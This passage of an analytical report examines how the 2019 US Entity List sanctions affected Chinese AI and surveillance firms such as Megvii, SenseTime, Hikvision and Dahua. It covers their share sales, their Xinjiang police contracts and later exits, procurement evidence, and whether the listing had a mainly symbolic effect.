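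Megvii then applied in March 2021 to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It told investors in its prospectus that the Entity List would not materially affect its business, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics giant Megvii approved for $925M IPO on Shanghai STAR exchange*. The exchange approved the application that September. Megvii still had to register the sale with China's securities regulator, which had not approved it 22 months later, Gao reported in *Alibaba-Backed AI startup Megvii revives IPO plans in Shanghai after setbacks*.

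By November 2024, Megvii's application to list on the STAR market had been pending for more than 1,340 days, and its newest accounts dated from 2021. That month the company's co-founder, Yin Qi, became chairman of Lifan, a vehicle maker. According to *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology* (Sun, 2024), exchange rules prevented him from chairing both companies, and Megvii had reportedly begun to withdraw the application. *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market* (Strom) reported the cancellation in December.

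The most likely reason for the three-year wait after the Shanghai exchange approved the application was the Chinese regulator's caution about a company with accumulated losses of more than RMB 14.6 billion. The 2019 US sanctions are a poor explanation, since the exchange knew about them when it gave its approval. The Treasury investment ban fits the dates better because it came three months after the approval, but it applied only to American investors, and a share sale in Shanghai depends mainly on Chinese ones.

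### Why Yitu's application failed

Yitu applied to the STAR Market in November 2020, hoping to raise RMB 7.5 billion. In March 2021 the exchange suspended its review at the company's request, and on 30 June Yitu withdrew. Regulators had not approved the application after a long review, according to South China Morning Post's *AI firm Yitu considers shifting initial public offering to Hong Kong*.

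Yitu's accounts contained much that could concern a regulator. The company lost RMB 1.3 billion on revenue of RMB 380 million in the first half of 2020, and its debts exceeded its assets by RMB 7.3 billion, although preferred shares may again account for part of the gap. Public bodies provided 90% of its revenue in 2019 and still provided 58% in the first half of 2020. Momentum Asia's *Why did this Chinese AI unicorn finally terminate its IPO application* reports these figures and questions whether Yitu is a solid company.

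Chinese regulators were also tightening their checks on all companies applying to list. Wu reported in *Inspection procedure is slowing China's IPO boom* that companies abandoned 70 applications to sell shares on the mainland in roughly the first quarter of 2021, up from 43 in the previous quarter.

Two other AI companies help to show that the Entity List had little to do with Yitu's withdrawal. Unisound, a loss-making voice recognition company that was not in the 2019 listing, withdrew from the STAR Market in February 2021, according to Caixin's *Voice Recognition Specialist Goes Silent on STAR Market IPO* (2021). CloudWalk, a facial recognition company, had been on the Entity List since May 2020. It applied within weeks of Yitu and got the exchange's clearance on 20 July 2021, three weeks after Yitu withdrew, according to EqualOcean, a Chinese research firm. CloudWalk was also unprofitable,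 so neither losses nor being on the Entity List was enough to block an application. Yitu withdrew five months before the Treasury investment ban applied to it, which leaves its finances and the stricter reviews as the most likely explanations.

### SenseTime's delayed sale in Hong Kong

SenseTime is the clearest case of a US measure interrupting a share sale, but the Treasury investment ban caused the interruption, not the company's 2019 addition to the Entity List. That earlier measure had not driven away its American shareholders. Fidelity, Qualcomm and the private equity firm Silver Lake still held stakes in December 2021.

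In August 2021 SenseTime was planning to raise $2 billion in Hong Kong, but by early December it was seeking at most $767 million. The Treasury had not yet banned Americans from investing in the company, so that ban cannot explain the cut. The 2019 sanctions may have put off some foreign buyers, but they were already in force when SenseTime made its $2 billion plan. Beijing's tougher treatment of technology companies in 2021 and SenseTime's lack of profits are at least as plausible explanations.

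On 10 December, the day SenseTime was due to set its share price, the Treasury added it to the investment ban. SenseTime postponed the sale three days later and promised refunds to people who had already paid for shares. On 20 December it started again, with the same target. Lung and Li (2021), in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors*, described the new terms. Nine cornerstone investors, who commit before a sale to buy a fixed amount, had agreed to take $512 million of shares:

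512 ÷ 767 ≈ 67%

SenseTime excluded American investors from the offering. The cornerstone investors were Chinese and included a state-backed national fund, several Shanghai investment bodies, the carmaker SAIC and a venture fund under Hong Kong's science park. Trading began on 30 December, 13 days later than planned.

The ban delayed SenseTime's share sale by less than two weeks and cut off new American money. It may also have lowered the share price, since there were fewer possible buyers. Much of the replacement money came from bodies tied to the Chinese state, which has also been a large customer for facial recognition.

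## Conduct in Xinjiang and the case for a mainly symbolic effect

Some of the listed companies had begun to pull out of Xinjiang before October 2019. Hawkins reported that SenseTime left a joint venture with Tangli Technology, which supplied data analysis and surveillance to the region's police. In 2018 SenseTime had also sold its 49% stake in SenseNets, a venture that turned out to hold location data on more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang. It attributed the sale to "business considerations". Megvii said it had earned no revenue in Xinjiang in the first half of 2019.

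The prospect of a listing may have caused the changes that came before it. The China Project's *‘Apocalyptic’*, an analysis from autumn 2019, reported that some of the companies had distanced themselves from Xinjiang because they anticipated action from Washington. It is uncertain how far they distanced themselves. A month before the listing, SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, told Bloomberg that police used the company's technology after buying it through third parties. Leaving a joint venture would not have stopped such purchases.

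### Contracts that ran as late as 2040

Hikvision and Dahua had much more to give up. Hikvision won five public-private partnerships in Xinjiang in 2017, worth RMB 1.86 billion (about $275 million) in total. Under this kind of contract the company finances and builds a surveillance system, runs it for years, and finally transfers it to the government. Healy, in *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, a 2022 white paper for IPVM, set out what each one covered. (His dollar values for the single contracts add up to slightly more than his total.)

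| Place | Value | Main contents | Hikvision to operate until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urumqi high-tech zone | $73m | About 30,000 cameras, police checkpoints, drones | 2028 |
| Yutian County | $58m | "Safe city" policing system, surveillance of mosques | 2034 |
| Lop County | $55m | Regional surveillance system, video analysis centre | Not given |
| Pishan County | $53m | Regional facial recognition, surveillance of mosques and a detention camp | 2040 |
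| Moyu County | $46m | About 35,000 cameras, surveillance of all 967 mosques and a detention camp | 2035 |

Dahua's projects were larger. IPVM's *Dahua Co-Founder Says Human Rights Sanctions Shows Strong Dahua Technology* valued them at almost $1 billion. One project in Yarkant County was worth $686 million, a fifth of Dahua's 2018 revenue, and included building and running a network of street-corner police posts.

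The 2019 listing left all these contracts in force. It restricted American supplies, but Hikvision had finished building its five systems in 2018 and could keep running them with the equipment already in place. In early 2020 the company was still advertising in Urumqi for an engineer to design "large-scale safe city projects", the industry's term for citywide camera networks, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*. Hikvision deleted the advertisement after IPVM asked about its work in the region. It said its Urumqi vacancies were for serving commercial customers, although this one had asked for experience in public security, transport or government projects.

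IPVM also found advertisements for Hikvision jobs inside a People's Armed Police base that were open only to Han Chinese. These are weaker evidence of what the company did after the listing, because nearly all date from 2017 to May 2019, and the one from December 2019 was a university's repost of an old notice.

Hikvision hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador, to review its work in Xinjiang. He told the company that some contracts contained "concerning language" about Uyghurs and mosques, which suggested that they targeted a whole group rather than criminals. *Surveillance Tech Series*, a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project (Setiwaldi, 2023), cites these remarks from a recording that reached the press in April 2023. Hikvision replied that it had not entered the contracts intending to abuse human rights, and it kept them.

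### The exits of December 2024

By then Commerce had targeted the contracts more directly. In March 2023 it added five Hikvision subsidiaries to the Entity List. Wang names them in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*, and they are the five companies that Hikvision had set up to run the five projects. The 2019 listing had not covered them because they were separately incorporated. They continued operating for more than 20 months after their own listing.

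On 13 December 2024 Hikvision announced in a stock exchange filing, *关于终止五个 PPP 项目合同的公告* (2024), that all five contracts had ended. According to the filing, Hikvision owned the project companies jointly with local government investment firms, construction had taken a year, and maintenance was to last 10 to 20 years. The two sides had negotiated the termination under the terms of the contracts. The project companies would settle their outstanding claims and debts and do no other business. Hikvision expected no material effect on its results.

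Dahua followed later that month. According to Reuters' *China's Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang*, the company and its subsidiaries had agreed to terminate or leave five projects that local governments in Xinjiang had awarded in 2016 and 2017. Some had already ended early and others were still running. Dahua said it would stop operating them, dispose of the assets and resolve the debts.

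Neither company gave a reason. Their silence is weak evidence of their motives, because Beijing has criticised or targeted firms that dropped Xinjiang suppliers, so a Chinese company that left because of American sanctions would be unwise to admit it.

### Why the companies may have left

Contract expiry is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least for Hikvision, because its four contracts with known end dates had 4 to 16 years left to run.

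Unpaid bills are a more plausible explanation. A company that finances a system itself relies on the local government to repay it over many years, and Chinese local governments were short of money by 2024. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* mentioned these shortfalls alongside the political pressure. Both companies also said they had debts to settle, though that would be true of anyone closing a project of this kind. Hikvision's forecast of no material effect is consistent with unpaid bills, because the original value of all five contracts was only 2% of its 2024 revenue, and it could have lost much of that money without much damage to its accounts. Hikvision did not disclose how much the counties owed, which would help settle the matter.

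The companies may also have wanted to protect their sales abroad. In 2024 Hikvision's overseas security business and its newer product lines together outsold its main domestic business for the first time, according to its *Annual/Quarterly Financial Reports*. Dahua had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme under which companies promise to respect human rights, in 2023. Dahua is unlikely to have been trying to protect American sales, since it had already sold its last wholly owned US subsidiary, as Lee (2024) noted in *In the News*. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* pointed to Latin America instead, but police in São Paulo had evidently begun using Dahua cameras for facial recognition before the company left Xinjiang. Europe seems more likely, because institutions there had objected specifically to the Xinjiang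 work.

The remaining explanation is sanctions, whether the 2019 listing, the 2023 listing or fear of further measures. The 2019 listing explains the departures poorly, because both companies had worked under it for more than five years. Commerce had also set no conditions for removal, so leaving would not have got them off the list. The 2023 listing explains Hikvision's departure better, but it named no Dahua subsidiary, and Dahua left within weeks of Hikvision. Fear of further measures could explain both departures. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and his choice for secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was a vocal critic of Hikvision. The US government had also been considering since May 2022 whether to put Hikvision on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which could have deterred banks around the world from dealing with the company.

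Because the two companies left at almost the same time, the most likely causes are ones they shared, such as fear of harsher sanctions and trouble getting paid. These may have reinforced each other, since a contract is easier to give up when payments are late. The 2019 listing probably influenced their conduct only indirectly, by marking the Xinjiang contracts as a risk that later measures could increase, and that influence was slow and uncertain.

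### Police surveillance since the listing

Nobody has reported that police removed any cameras because of the exits. Hikvision did not name a successor to run its systems. Local authorities already owned part of the project companies, and the contracts were meant to end with a transfer to the government, so the authorities are probably running the systems themselves or paying another contractor to run them. The exit announcements covered only the named projects, and neither company promised to stop selling equipment in Xinjiang. Dahua had five subsidiaries there in 2021, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series*.

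Hikvision's equipment would be hard to remove in any case. Healy found a tender from the Aksu area in which officials justified buying from Hikvision without competition. They said most of the region's county and city "stability maintenance" command centres already used Hikvision's platform, so another brand might not connect reliably.

The best recent evidence on who supplies the police comes from *Monitoring the Frontier*, a 2026 report by C4ADS, a Washington research group. C4ADS collected 112,077 procurement records from Xinjiang, dated September 2020 to April 2025, and another 21,572 from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that governs parts of the region. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) gives these figures. C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any contract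 that contained at least two, since a single term might appear in an order for school computers.

*The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports 368 flagged contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which had public security bureaus as buyers. The leading suppliers were Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology with 14 contracts, the regional branch of China Mobile with 10, and CCS Public Information Industry with seven. None of the eight companies from the 2019 listing is among these three. Their absence does not show that the listing drove them out, because the supplier named on a contract may be an installer who buys the cameras from someone else.

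These records show that the authorities kept buying surveillance systems for years after the listing. They don't show whether purchases rose or fell, because the Xinjiang records begin 11 months after the listing. C4ADS also warned that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on government websites. Tatlow writes that the surveillance "is only growing", but there is no published count of cameras, checkpoints or police stops in Xinjiang before and after 2019 to test that. Even if purchases fell, the sanctions might not be the cause, because the region bought tens of thousands of cameras in 2017 and 2018 and may not have needed many more.

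American technology has not disappeared from the region either. C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) found that Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 refer to American and Taiwanese products across data centre projects. It concluded that export controls do not adequately deal with the supply of surveillance technology to China. A product's name in a planning document does not prove that anyone delivered it, or that delivery was illegal. Still, this is close to the kind of evidence that should be used to judge whether Commerce achieved its narrow aim, and it suggests that Commerce did not.

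### Disagreement over the listing's value

Early forecasts differed. The China Project's analysis described investors losing confidence and engineers leaving, and one Chinese AI executive called the effects "apocalyptic". Pascale Fung, who directed an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, expected little lasting financial damage, but she told Elegant (2019), in *The Trump Administration Blacklisted Chinese A.I. Startups*, that being on the list was "really bad for their image". By May 2020 Hawkins found the fallout "muted". Fung's financial forecast has held up better, given that the larger companies' sales grew, although the delays to Megvii's share sale partly support the more pessimistic view.

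Uyghur activists disagreed about whether the listing helped anyone in Xinjiang. Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project told Hawkins that it was "a major step" and the most concrete response to the crisis so far. Otkur Arslan, an activist in the Netherlands, called the sanctions "symbolic at best", because other companies could supply the same technology, and said he had seen no improvement. Both can be right, because Morgret was comparing the listing with the very little that other governments had done, while Arslan was comparing it with what Uyghurs needed. Arslan's point about other suppliers looks stronger now than it did in 2020, since the C4ADS records show plenty of them.

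Two American analysts were more worried about harm to the United States. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, saw a risk of "losing visibility" into China's AI capabilities. Matt Sheehan, who writes about technology ties between the two countries, would not bet against Chinese firms developing "good-enough replacements" for American chips. Later evidence supports Sheehan, at least for cameras. The New York Fed economists found that firms under US export controls quickly took on Chinese suppliers. Nobody seems to have tried to measure how much knowledge of Chinese research the United States lost, which is much harder than tracking suppliers.

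Rights groups have mostly concluded that more pressure is needed. In 2023 Setiwaldi judged that trade restrictions were "having some impact" on Hikvision's sales, citing a fall in Europe and North America the year before, but she called for wider bans on components, public purchases and investment that would cover every surveillance company in the region. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) described a decade of severe repression and also called for a stronger international response. Neither source measures the effect of the 2019 listing, but groups that follow Xinjiang closely would presumably have noticed if it had eased the repression.

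### What the signal changed

A purely symbolic measure can still have an effect if others act on it. The clearest case is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global. In January 2020, three months after the listing, its Council on Ethics recommended selling the fund's shares in Hikvision because of serious human rights violations. The central bank, which manages the fund, sold them, though no American rule required it to. The council may well have reached the same view without the listing, but the timing is at least consistent with some influence.

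Other organizations with more at stake did less. MIT reviewed its partnership with SenseTime but told Hawkins that it would not return the company's donations, which supported 27 research projects. Fidelity promised to "monitor this issue closely" and kept its shares. The UN Global Compact admitted Dahua four years after the listing. *Dahua Joins UN Compact Prohibiting Human Rights Abuses, Despite Own Record* (Rollet, 2023) quotes a director of the Uyghur Human Rights Project who called the admission "frankly shocking". In China, the listing may have been good publicity. Within a week, Dahua's co-founder Zhu Jiangming told a newspaper that the listing proved the company had "a strong technological capability". Hikvision's sales to Chinese public bodies rose for the next two years.

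Business partners became more cautious towards unlisted companies as well as listed ones. The China Project reported in 2019 that American firms were already wary of Chinese AI start-ups that might be listed next. The New York Fed study later found in supplier records that American exporters had also dropped unlisted Chinese customers. This is a flaw in a measure meant to single out companies involved in repression, because a start-up would gain less from refusing police work in Xinjiang if American partners avoided it anyway.

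The 2019 listing, the first made explicitly over human rights, has had a more lasting effect as a precedent. Commerce added eight more Chinese technology companies within eight months, and in March 2023, when it listed the Hikvision subsidiaries, it confirmed that "protecting human rights worldwide" was a ground for listing. Officials can now list a surveillance company anywhere without arguing that its cameras threaten American security.
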